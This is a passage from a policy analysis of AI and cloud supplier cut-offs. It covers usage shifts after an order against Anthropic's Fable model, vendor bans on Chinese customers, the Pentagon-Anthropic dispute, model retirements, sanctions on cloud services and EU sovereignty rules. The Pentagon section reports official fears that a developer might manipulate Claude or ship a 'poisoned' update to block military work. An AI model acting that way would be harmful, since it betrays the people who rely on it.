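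*Quantitative Analysis* avoids this problem by covering all 446 models that it could track on OpenRouter. It argues that GLM took Anthropic's share, because GLM rose from nothing to 6.7% in the second half of June while Anthropic fell from 20.7% to 17.6%. But in its own table, the combined share of the five Chinese suppliers it lists fell from 67.6% in the week of Fable's launch to 65.8% in the last week of June. GLM's gain coincided with losses at three other Chinese suppliers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent. OpenAI gained 1.6 points, so some of Anthropic's customers may have moved to another American company. Anthropic's fall also looks larger because Fable's launch had just raised its share from 19.1% to 20.7%.

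The analysis also has daily figures for GLM, which allow a better test. Before the order, the older GLM-5.1 processed about 63 billion tokens a day. On the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after the order, it processed 42, 36 and 50 billion. GLM's maker, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.2 on Tuesday 16 June, and the two models together processed 262 billion tokens that day. Z.ai released the weights the next day, and the total reached 600 billion. It later settled at around 330 billion a day.

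The release of GLM-5.2 explains the timing of the rise in GLM's use better than the order does. If fear of losing access had sent people to GLM, some of them should have started using it before the new model came out, but its use was still below normal on Monday, a working day. Some developers may still have spent the days before the release looking for a replacement and then chosen GLM-5.2 because it was new.

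### What the gateways leave out

Neither gateway's traffic is a fair sample of AI use. As Yicai Global notes, OpenRouter's figures exclude requests that go straight to a developer, use through the big cloud companies, consumer apps, and models that organisations run on their own machines. A gateway is much more useful to a programmer who changes models every week than to a hospital with a long contract with a single supplier. Among Vercel's larger customers, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July. Even a real effect of the order would be hard to detect amid so much switching, and gateway customers would probably react to a shock faster than most organisations could.

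Token counts also give heavy weight to long, cheap, automated jobs. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* also ranks models by the share of teams using them. By that measure, nine of the top ten models in mid-November came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and none came from DeepSeek. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. Models also differ in how much text they produce for the same job. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens per task and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uses 16,000, so counting tokens makes GLM look more than twice as popular for the same amount of work.

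For a regulator, the most serious gap in these figures is that they omit copies running on a company's own hardware. Vercel's open-weight shares count only requests to four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) that host their own models. Customers making those requests still depend on a supplier that can cut them off, but if it does, they can download the same model or rent it elsewhere.

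### Price, new models and fear

Price explains a lot of the growth in tokens. Open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens in June for under 4% of the spending, as one would expect if customers were sending them cheap, repetitive work. In September, developers told the Chinese news service Yicai that there was no need to pay tens of times more for a top model unless the task was complex. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* also quotes Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS, who said that companies were looking more closely at what they got for each token. Xiong thought that interest in Chinese open models among leading technology companies had sped up from May to June. That period includes the order, but also the launches of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2.

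Price is a weaker explanation for the rise in July, when the open-weight share of spending more than doubled. Nearly all the increase went to GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Customers who only wanted the cheapest option would have stayed with DeepSeek. Vercel attributes the increase to these being the first open-weight models good enough to take a meaningful share of work from closed models.

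Fear of a cut-off could most plausibly have played a part here, since valuable work started moving to open models just after the government had shown that it could take a closed one away. But if fear drove the move, Anthropic should have lost the most, and its share of spending rose from 61% to 65% in July. Most of the share that closed developers lost came from Google. Customers worried about the government in general might have left Google as readily as Anthropic, but the order had not taken away any of Google's models.

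Online discussion supports this. *Quantitative Analysis* followed posts on Hacker News and Reddit, two sites popular with programmers, and found that anger at the government peaked on 12 June and then faded. By 2 July, complaints about Anthropic's business practices had overtaken it, largely because of the terms on which Fable had returned, and users were arguing more about usage limits than about export controls. People who post on these sites are not typical customers, but they are among those best able to switch to other models.

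The order was probably a minor cause of the move to open-weight models that the gateways had recorded by August. It may still have helped GLM-5.2 by removing the strongest competing coding model in the week of its launch, but usage figures can't separate that effect from the new model's own appeal. Any effect on large organisations would take longer to appear, because they have to test a model, buy hardware and wait for contracts to end.

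### Companies that already used several suppliers

Large European companies had begun to protect themselves before the order. For *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, a Reuters report of 22 June, Marchandon spoke to executives at a technology conference in Paris the week after the shutdown. Siemens, the carmaker Renault, the telecoms company Orange and the data-analysis firm ChapsVision all said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one provider. They could not have set this up in a few days, so the order can at most have made them speed up.

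The companies described hedging by using models from several developers, rather than abandoning American ones. Siemens used DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron alongside other American and European models. Cedrik Neike, who runs its Digital Industries division, said that people often confuse sovereignty with self-sufficiency, which he called "absolutely not the way to do it". ChapsVision used Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Qwen and Mistral, a French developer. To ChapsVision, sovereignty meant having a credible alternative ready in case a key service went down. Renault worked with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, though it was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way.

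Cost came up in the same interviews. Renault said that rising token costs were forcing it to adapt, and Orange predicted that executives would be "obsessed with cost per token" by the end of the year. A second supplier protects a company against a cut-off and also lets it send simple work to a cheaper model, so the executives themselves might not know how much of their hedging was due to the US government and how much to cost.

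Orange was the most outspoken about the order. It said the restrictions had made clear how much Europe needed an AI service "that will never be switched off on a whim". It also compared running a Chinese model on European computers to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. Orange sells computing services, so it profits if customers worry about losing access. So does Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Its head of AI, Joelle Pineau, told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that "the phone has been ringing constantly". osna.fm's *Anthropic US Restrictions Propel Global Demand for Non-American AI Competitors* reports that governments, companies and investors had all been in touch, though an enquiry doesn't commit anyone to buying or investing.

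Five months later, Orange was selling businesses a French-hosted "Protected Mode" for its AI service. *Orange's Protected Mode runs OpenAI and Qwen models, not Anthropic's* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mode offered American models from OpenAI and Chinese models from Qwen, and that switching it on cost nothing extra. Hosting in France can keep a customer's data in the country, but it protects against a cut-off by the developer only if the model is open-weight, as Qwen is.

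## Cut-offs and retirements decided by AI companies

AI companies also cut off customers without a government order. OpenAI and Anthropic have shut out Chinese companies, and developers of closed models regularly retire old versions. In one dispute, the customer acted first when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic in early 2026, partly because officials said the company might interfere with Claude during a military operation.

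There is little sign that these events made customers switch to open-weight models. Many Chinese companies found ways to keep using the American models, the Pentagon turned to another supplier of closed models, and researchers began using open-weight models alongside closed ones.

### The bans on Chinese customers

OpenAI has never offered its services in mainland China, but until 2024 it did little to stop developers there from using its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. On 24 June 2024, it began emailing these developers to say that it would block their requests from 9 July. In a statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *Chinese AI firms court OpenAI users as it plans API restrictions*, OpenAI mentioned only "additional steps" against traffic from unsupported regions. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* suggests that the company may have expected new American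 rules on cloud access, or wanted to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling its models.

Chinese developers saw a chance to win customers. Until 25 July, Baidu offered people leaving OpenAI 50 million free tokens, plus enough to match their OpenAI usage. Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, offered 150 million. Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* (2024) describes a half-price plan from the start-up 01.AI. All these services ran on the Chinese companies' own computers, so customers who switched would still have depended on a supplier.

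There are no reliable figures for how many accepted, and customers had easier options. On 25 June, Microsoft published instructions for moving from OpenAI's API to Azure, its cloud service, which sold the same models to companies in China. Developers could also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or go through a reseller. Developers who used servers abroad noticed no immediate change, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI enforces harsher API restrictions on unsupported countries* (2024). Lu found that developers on social media doubted Chinese models could replace OpenAI's yet. They had put up with VPNs and unreliable connections to use OpenAI's models, which Lu takes as a sign of how far behind the Chinese models were.

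Anthropic's ban of September 2025 went further, because it covered Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to build military applications or train competing models. The announcement set no deadline for existing customers to leave. The next day, Zhipu invited them to switch to GLM-4.5. They only had to replace a web address in their software, according to TelecomLive's *China’s AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025). GLM-4.5 is an open-weight model, so the offer could have led customers to a system that nobody can withdraw.

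Many users in China seem to have stayed with Claude. *Claude Code's Future in China* (2026), from the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, quotes the writer Afra Wang, who met a few dozen AI developers in and around Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026. None used Chinese coding tools, and they mentioned Claude more than any other model, though Wang warned of confirmation bias. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* cites a July *Financial Times* report that ByteDance and Ant Financial were accessing Claude through cloud services, subsidiaries in Singapore and VPNs.

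These customers kept using the supplier's models without arranging a backup, but the ban gave them a reason to hide who they were. A ban like this can leave a supplier with many of the same users but less information about them.

Anthropic started asking some customers for a government ID and a photo of themselves to verify their identity, Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*. It also hid code in its programming tool, Claude Code, to identify Chinese users. After users discovered the code, an Anthropic engineer called it an experiment to stop account abuse and distillation, and said the company would remove it.

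Alibaba then ordered its employees to delete Claude. Ding notes that not all other Chinese companies followed, and a Chinese government security warning gave users the option of upgrading to a clean version instead of uninstalling the tool. The research firm IDC says Alibaba's own coding tool, Qoder, has 47.6% of the Chinese market. Ding suspects that this figure comes from company surveys, which would miss employees who secretly use Claude Code.

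The bans may have had a larger effect on the supply of alternatives. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) credits the absence of OpenAI's products with spurring the growth of Chinese models, some of which are now available to everyone else as open-weight substitutes. But Chinese regulators told Tencent and Ant in 2023 not to offer ChatGPT to the public, so Chinese developers would have had some protection from American competition even if OpenAI had accepted Chinese customers.

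### The Pentagon's fear of interference

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems.

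The fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off was part of the government's case from the start. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the court that such interference was "reasonably likely".

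Anthropic replied with evidence that it had no way to do this, and the government did not rebut it. The Pentagon used special versions of Claude on systems that Anthropic could not enter. Once a model was installed there, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or read the requests sent to it. It could only supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. A customer with enough bargaining power can therefore use a closed model that its developer cannot shut off.

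In a second statement a week later, Michael did not repeat the claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down, and discussed only the risk from updates. The government later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the government's case rested on distrust of Anthropic.

As one practical reason for that distrust, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. A commander could object to this requirement without suspecting sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's policies, similarly argues that a military that depends on a vendor's model faces uncertainty if the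 vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

The courts disagreed about the designation. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the designation was illegal and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear is about how Anthropic builds its models, and would apply even if the company had no remote off-switch.

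The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon had other closed suppliers. At a meeting three days before the break, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over the military. When the break came, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. The announcement does not show which of Claude's tasks OpenAI took over, but OpenAI's leading models are also closed, and it too could supply a poisoned update. An open-weight developer could do the same if the Pentagon wanted new versions. Changing suppliers got the Pentagon contract terms it preferred but did not remove the technical risk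 it had described.

The government did not give up Anthropic's best technology either. The National Security Agency and NASA began using an early version of Mythos in April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling.

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Most customers, such as a foreign hospital or a small software company, can't make that kind of threat, so they have more reason to keep a model that they can run themselves.

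### Retired models and research that nobody can repeat

A scientist who wants to repeat a published experiment needs the model that the original authors used, and the developer may have retired it.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how common this problem is in medical research. They searched PubMed for papers since 2022 that applied a specific language model to a biomedical task, and looked up retirement dates for the 50 most used models. This gave 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting a paper once for each model it used.

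In 41.6% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years afterwards. Only 2.9% of mentions were of models already retired at publication, so the 41.6% mostly reflects experiments that will become impossible to repeat within two years of publication. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 after 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after that. The 41.6% share could rise, because OpenAI had not yet set a retirement date for GPT-4o, the second most used model.

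*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in research on language technology. Of the 74,029 papers it examined, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34.3% of those 20,575 papers had used at least one model that its developer had since shut down. For 1,348 papers, all the closed models they used from these companies had been shut down. Vague reporting made the problem worse, as only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version.

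Both teams suggest open weights as a remedy. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend them for work that others must be able to repeat years later, with a copy of the weights stored alongside the paper. Dong and colleagues would also let authors keep using closed models if they either publish the raw outputs or name an open-weight substitute and report its performance.

Researchers have been using more open-weight models, though not necessarily for this reason. Dong and colleagues give these shares for papers at the three main conferences in the field:

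| Year | Used an open-weight model | Used a closed model from the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23% | 33% |
| 2024 | 67% | 62% |
| 2025 | 82% | 65% |
| 2026 | 88% | 65% |

The last column levelled off, whereas it should have fallen if retirements had driven researchers away from closed models. At least 53% of the 2026 papers must have used both closed and open-weight models. This resembles hedging, but researchers may also have used open-weight models because they improved quickly in these years and can be examined and retrained. The study does not test which reason mattered most.

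Medical researchers still rely mainly on closed models. Commercial closed models accounted for 77.7% of the biomedical mentions and open-weight models for 12.2%. Wolfrath and colleagues themselves used GPT-4o to read the abstracts, and they acknowledge that better performance and more mature tools attract researchers to commercial models.

### How much warning users had

| Cut-off | Notice | Earlier warning signs |
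|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on China, 2024 | About two weeks | OpenAI had never supported China |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | No transition period announced | Anthropic already banned use from China itself |
| Federal agencies' removal of Claude, 2026 | 180 days for the Pentagon, hours for some civilian agencies | Months of negotiation and a three-day ultimatum |
| Routine retirement | At least 60 days at Anthropic | Developers eventually retire most closed models |

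Customers in China had little notice, but they already knew that they were using services without permission. Chinese-owned businesses in places such as Singapore, where Anthropic sold Claude, had the most reason to be surprised in 2025. James notes in *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* that some customers had built customer service and internal programming around the model, and that Anthropic had not explained how it would apply the rule to cloud resellers.

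In the Pentagon dispute, the government itself gave the shortest notice. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude on the day of Trump's announcement. The following Monday, the health department told staff to identify any work that depended on Claude and look for alternatives. Those employees had done nothing to provoke the dispute, much like the customers who lost Fable in June.

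Retirement is the easiest cut-off to plan for. By mid-July 2026, for example, OpenAI had announced that it would retire the original GPT-5 on 11 December. That gave businesses almost five months to test a replacement, but a replacement does not help a scientist whose results depend on GPT-5 itself. Wolfrath and colleagues point out that peer review and publication alone can use up much of a model's supported life, so readers may have only a few months to repeat an experiment before the model is retired.

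## Cloud services cut off by sanctions, and Europe's efforts to depend less on US providers

Companies and governments relied on American cloud services long before they relied on AI models. A cloud provider rents out storage, computing power and software such as email. These run on its own machines, so it can suspend a customer as easily as an AI developer can. Two disputes in 2025 showed how sanctions (government bans on dealing with named people or organisations) can interrupt these services. A few European public bodies have since left American providers or are trying to, but the European market overall has barely changed.

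### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The Court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited Court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

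Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to ...". Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports that, according to Microsoft, the Court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.

Smith's statement and the staff's may both be true, because Smith was talking about services to an institution with about 900 staff, while the staff were talking about one man's account. The disagreement is over who closed that account, and outsiders can't settle it without records from Microsoft or the Court.

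The United States added ten more judges and prosecutors to the list by December. According to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article by the news site Justice Info, the Court responded to the sanctions by making backup copies of evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with it. On 31 October it also confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package developed by a company that the German government owns. Anyone may copy and run open-source software, so no supplier can take it back, much as with a downloaded AI model.

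However, the Court was still using Microsoft products in early 2026, and it was unclear how far the switch had got. The prosecutor's office also keeps evidence on systems from two other American companies. One is Relativity, with which the Court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract in 2022. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the sanctions on individuals had not stopped investigations but that sanctions on the whole Court would "bring things to a halt".

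### Nayara Energy's week without Microsoft

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns nearly half of Nayara. On 18 July 2025, the EU included Nayara in a new round of sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. Within days, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes Nayara's complaint that it also could not access its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

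Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to resume service. It argued that no Indian or American law required the suspension and, according to S&P Global, blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's rules. Nayara hired an Indian email provider, Rediff, as a stopgap, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU, the Lokmat Times reported.

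Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services just before the hearing, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). In WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), Nayara credits the court's "prompt intervention" and says the judges disposed of the case in its favour. But the judges apparently never had to decide whether the sanctions required a suspension, so another customer in Nayara's position can't rely on the outcome.

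The suspension seems to have done little lasting damage. Nayara said its data was intact and its business had not been disrupted. The refinery cut its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

In this case a European measure affected an Indian company, Nayara, through its American supplier, whereas Europeans usually worry about orders from Washington. A European supplier would have been even less free to keep serving Nayara. Changing suppliers can therefore replace one government's power over a customer with another's.

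### Why suppliers stop more than they have to

When a government adds a person or organisation to a sanctions list, everyone under its jurisdiction must stop supplying them with whatever the order covers. Cloud providers and other suppliers check the list against their customer records and suspend any customers on it, who have no say in the decision. American sanctions apply to American companies even when the customer is abroad. EU sanctions apply to any business done wholly or partly in the EU, so an international company like Microsoft has to consider both.

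The wording of sanctions is often vague. The order against Khan threatened anyone who gave him "financial, material, or technological support" with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Zoé Paris, who works for a coalition of organisations that support the Court, told Justice Info that her colleagues ask themselves every day what terms like "material support" mean.

A supplier might cut off a customer that it could probably keep legally. Suppose the customer brings in $50,000 of profit a year, and the penalty for breaking the sanctions is $1 million. Cutting the customer off is cheaper if the chance of a penalty is above 5%, because the expected penalty is then more than $50,000. A supplier whose lawyers are 90% sure that the service is legal may therefore still stop it. The possibility of prison makes the supplier more cautious still. This calculation leaves out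 what the customer loses.

Lawyers call this overcompliance. When the sanctions still named only Khan, two American human rights organisations stopped working with the Court altogether, and Quell reports that staff at one of them stopped answering the Court's emails. Khan also lost access to his bank accounts in Britain, which had not imposed the sanctions. The Dutch government, as the Court's host, has been talking to the Court's suppliers to prevent more of this. A supplier can ask the government behind the sanctions what they cover, but suspending the customer while it waits for an answer is less risky.

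### Which public bodies have moved

Individual public authorities in Germany, France and the Netherlands have replaced particular Microsoft products, and most of the large projects replace office software and email rather than a whole cloud system. Nolan's claim that the three countries have moved Microsoft off public-sector infrastructure is therefore too broad.

| Public body | What it is replacing | Scale | Reported cost | Start |
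|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | Microsoft Office | Unclear | – | Confirmed October 2025 |
| Schleswig-Holstein, Germany | Microsoft Office and email | About 30,000 staff | €9 million in 2026 | Decided by 2024 |
| Austrian armed forces | Microsoft Office | About 16,000 workstations | – | Planned from 2020 |
| City of Lyon, France | Microsoft Office and, gradually, Windows | About 10,000 staff | – | Announced June 2025 |
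| European Parliament | Google search | – | – | By June 2026 |

Schleswig-Holstein has gone furthest. By October 2025 the state had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source software. In December its digital ministry said nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax offices had switched to LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. The ministry expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, more than the one-off cost of €9 million.

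Given the dates, the 2025 cut-offs probably caused little of this. Schleswig-Holstein had already chosen LibreOffice, and the Austrian armed forces began planning because they expected Microsoft to move Office to the cloud. Lyon announced its plan a month after the news about Khan's email, but a city would normally need longer than that to prepare such a change. Only the Court clearly moved because of sanctions, which targeted its own staff.

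Some moves away from US providers also fail. Munich switched about 15,000 computers to the open-source system Linux, but its council voted in 2017 to go back to Windows.

### What the market shares show

According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU-based providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about that level since. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70%.

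These figures are not evidence of a general exit. A few public bodies have stopped using American providers for some of their software, others have prepared a fallback, and much of the rest has only been announced. The EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, according to a Commission strategy quoted in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Schleswig-Holstein's licence savings are less than 0.01% of that.

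Market shares can understate the shift away from US providers. An authority that runs free software on its own servers may not buy any cloud service to replace the old one, so its move barely raises European providers' share. Long contracts delay other moves. The market is also growing fast, so European providers have had to grow just as fast to keep their 15%.

Moving is also expensive. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission estimates that a medium-sized municipality would pay €4.7 million to €6 million over five years to move about 30% of its systems to a sovereign cloud (one protected from foreign interference). A ministry would pay €16.6 million to €18.6 million.

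The cloud figures are less reassuring for AI companies than they look. A municipality may stay with an American cloud provider because leaving costs millions, even if it takes the risk of a cut-off seriously. Many AI customers can switch models for far less, in some cases by changing one line of code, so the same level of worry could drive more of them away.

### Microsoft's promises and the "sovereign" clouds

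American suppliers have tried to keep worried customers by making it harder to cut off their service. On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the news about Khan's email, Smith promised that Microsoft would challenge in court any government order to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe. Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. If it lost in court, European partners could keep services running with backup copies of its code stored in Switzerland.

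The promise might not have helped in either of the 2025 disputes. The Court is neither a national government nor the Commission, and Nayara is an Indian company. Sanctions on one official also do not stop Microsoft's European operations, so they may not be the kind of order it promised to fight. A lawsuit does not suspend an order unless a judge agrees, and Anthropic had to comply with the Fable order within hours.

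The backup code could be more useful, since the US government would find it hard to seize a copy in Switzerland. But the partners would need the code only after Microsoft had lost in court, and by then a US order might forbid Microsoft to hand it over. US export rules can also apply to American software that is already abroad. A partner that already had the code and had practised running it would be much better placed, though it would still need people who could write security updates without Microsoft.

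Some suppliers have gone further and separated the cloud's operation from the American parent company. In France, Orange and the consulting company Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud software from its own data centres. Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, offers a similar service to German authorities. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. Local subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU and have access to a copy of the source code, but Amazon still owns these subsidiaries.

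An American order to Microsoft could stop software updates to Bleu and Delos. Their machines would keep running, but a cloud service becomes dangerous to use without security updates. Amazon's European service has the staff and code to continue alone for a time, but its managers would have to defy Amazon, or Amazon would have to defy the US government. The Pentagon was better protected with its copies of Claude, because Anthropic had no means of switching them off.

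The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, also lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

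Microsoft's commitments can therefore delay a cut-off and make it more embarrassing for the government that orders it, but Microsoft would still have to obey US law. The delay is much more useful to customers who fear a hasty decision than to those who fear a determined US government.

### The EU's Technological Sovereignty Package

The European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the Fable order. It contains a draft law on semiconductors, the draft Cloud and AI Development Act, and strategies for open-source software and for AI in energy. Nolan puts the package's investment target at €422 billion over ten years and notes that the Commission has not settled where the money will come from.

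The cloud proposal would sort services for public bodies into four levels. EU countries would assess how much harm an interruption or a leak could do, then decide which level each use needs. The last two columns of the table below follow the Commission's impact assessment, as reported by Agence Europe.

| Level | Main requirements | Estimated share of public-sector uses | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
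|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | 70% | Generally yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too, and protection against foreign sanctions and data access | 20% | Yes, if it shows that no foreign government can interfere |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with an exception for approved countries | 9% | Not at present |
| 4 | EU ownership and control, including control of all the software | 1% | No |

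Only about a tenth of uses would therefore need a European-owned provider. This figure is rough because the Commission based it on discussions with three public authorities.

Level 1 does little to prevent a cut-off, since an American company can suspend a service in Frankfurt as easily as one in Virginia. The hardest question is how officials would apply level 2. According to Inside Global Tech, level 2 would require a foreign-controlled provider to have legal, technical and organisational measures to keep its service running and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. A strict reading would exclude almost any company with an American parent. If officials instead accept separate staff and contractual promises, a fifth of public-sector uses could run on services that a US order might still interrupt.

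In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) expect that the lenient reading will be possible and think the law will probably preserve the status quo. They warn that the levels could become upper limits, because authorities could not easily ask for more protection than the assessment assigns them. They also criticise the proposal for ignoring dependence on foreign hardware. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who founded a group that campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington.

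The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several critics, mostly non-European, regard the proposal as discriminatory. The proposal's preference for European suppliers is fairly mild, however. Public bodies would have to consider how much a bid contributes to Europe's technology industry, but the proposal suggests giving this at most 15 points out of 120.

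The Commission itself does not expect the law to cause a large move away from American providers. It wants European providers to hold 30% of the market by 2035, twice their present share, but their share reaches only 17% in its most optimistic scenario and falls to 10% in its pessimistic one.

The proposal cannot become law until Parliament and the EU's national governments agree on the text, and Parliament was still working on its position in November. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reports that members of Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies while helping European industry grow. One dispute is over private companies that run critical services, such as telecoms networks. The Commission's version would let the Commission impose risk assessments on some of them later. Connect Europe, which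 represents large telecoms operators, is worried about mandatory sovereignty rules for such companies, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*.

The law firm Pinsent Masons says that complex digital laws typically take one to three years to pass, which would put adoption between mid-2027 and mid-2029. In its cost estimates, the Commission assumes that public bodies will spend three years moving their systems, starting in 2030.

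## Key escrow and export controls on encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try.

Leaving an American cloud provider may cost a city millions, but anyone can replace an encryption program by downloading another. Encryption is therefore a good case for studying how customers respond when a government limits a product it controls. In the 1990s, the US government promoted an encryption chip to which it held spare keys, and it restricted exports of strong encryption without spare keys. Only one company ever built a full product around the chip, and foreign firms advertised strong encryption that American firms could not export. It is harder to tell whether the restrictions created those foreign firms or just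 helped them.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into a telephone and encrypted calls to other phones with the same device. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, which made a wiretap practically useless at the time. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would buy the device, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to use it, and AT&T recalled the original model.

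The government announced the new system, called key escrow, in April 1993. It depended on a tamper-resistant part called the Clipper chip, and it worked like this:

1. Every chip had its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held a share of that key, and neither share was any use without the other.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a session key, a temporary key for that call alone.
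3. Each chip then sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key, which the chip had encrypted with its permanent key. The other chip would not decrypt the call until it had received a valid field.
4. Investigators tapping the line recorded both the call and the field, and read the serial number with a key common to all the chips.
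5. They took the serial number to the two agencies, combined the two shares, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

In 1994 Blaze found that the check on this field was too weak, so a user could pass it with a field that was useless to investigators. The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw would not help a third party listen in, but could leave Clipper no more useful to the government than encryption already on sale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent agency of today's CAISI, replied that the system still met its basic design aim and that using it was strictly voluntary.

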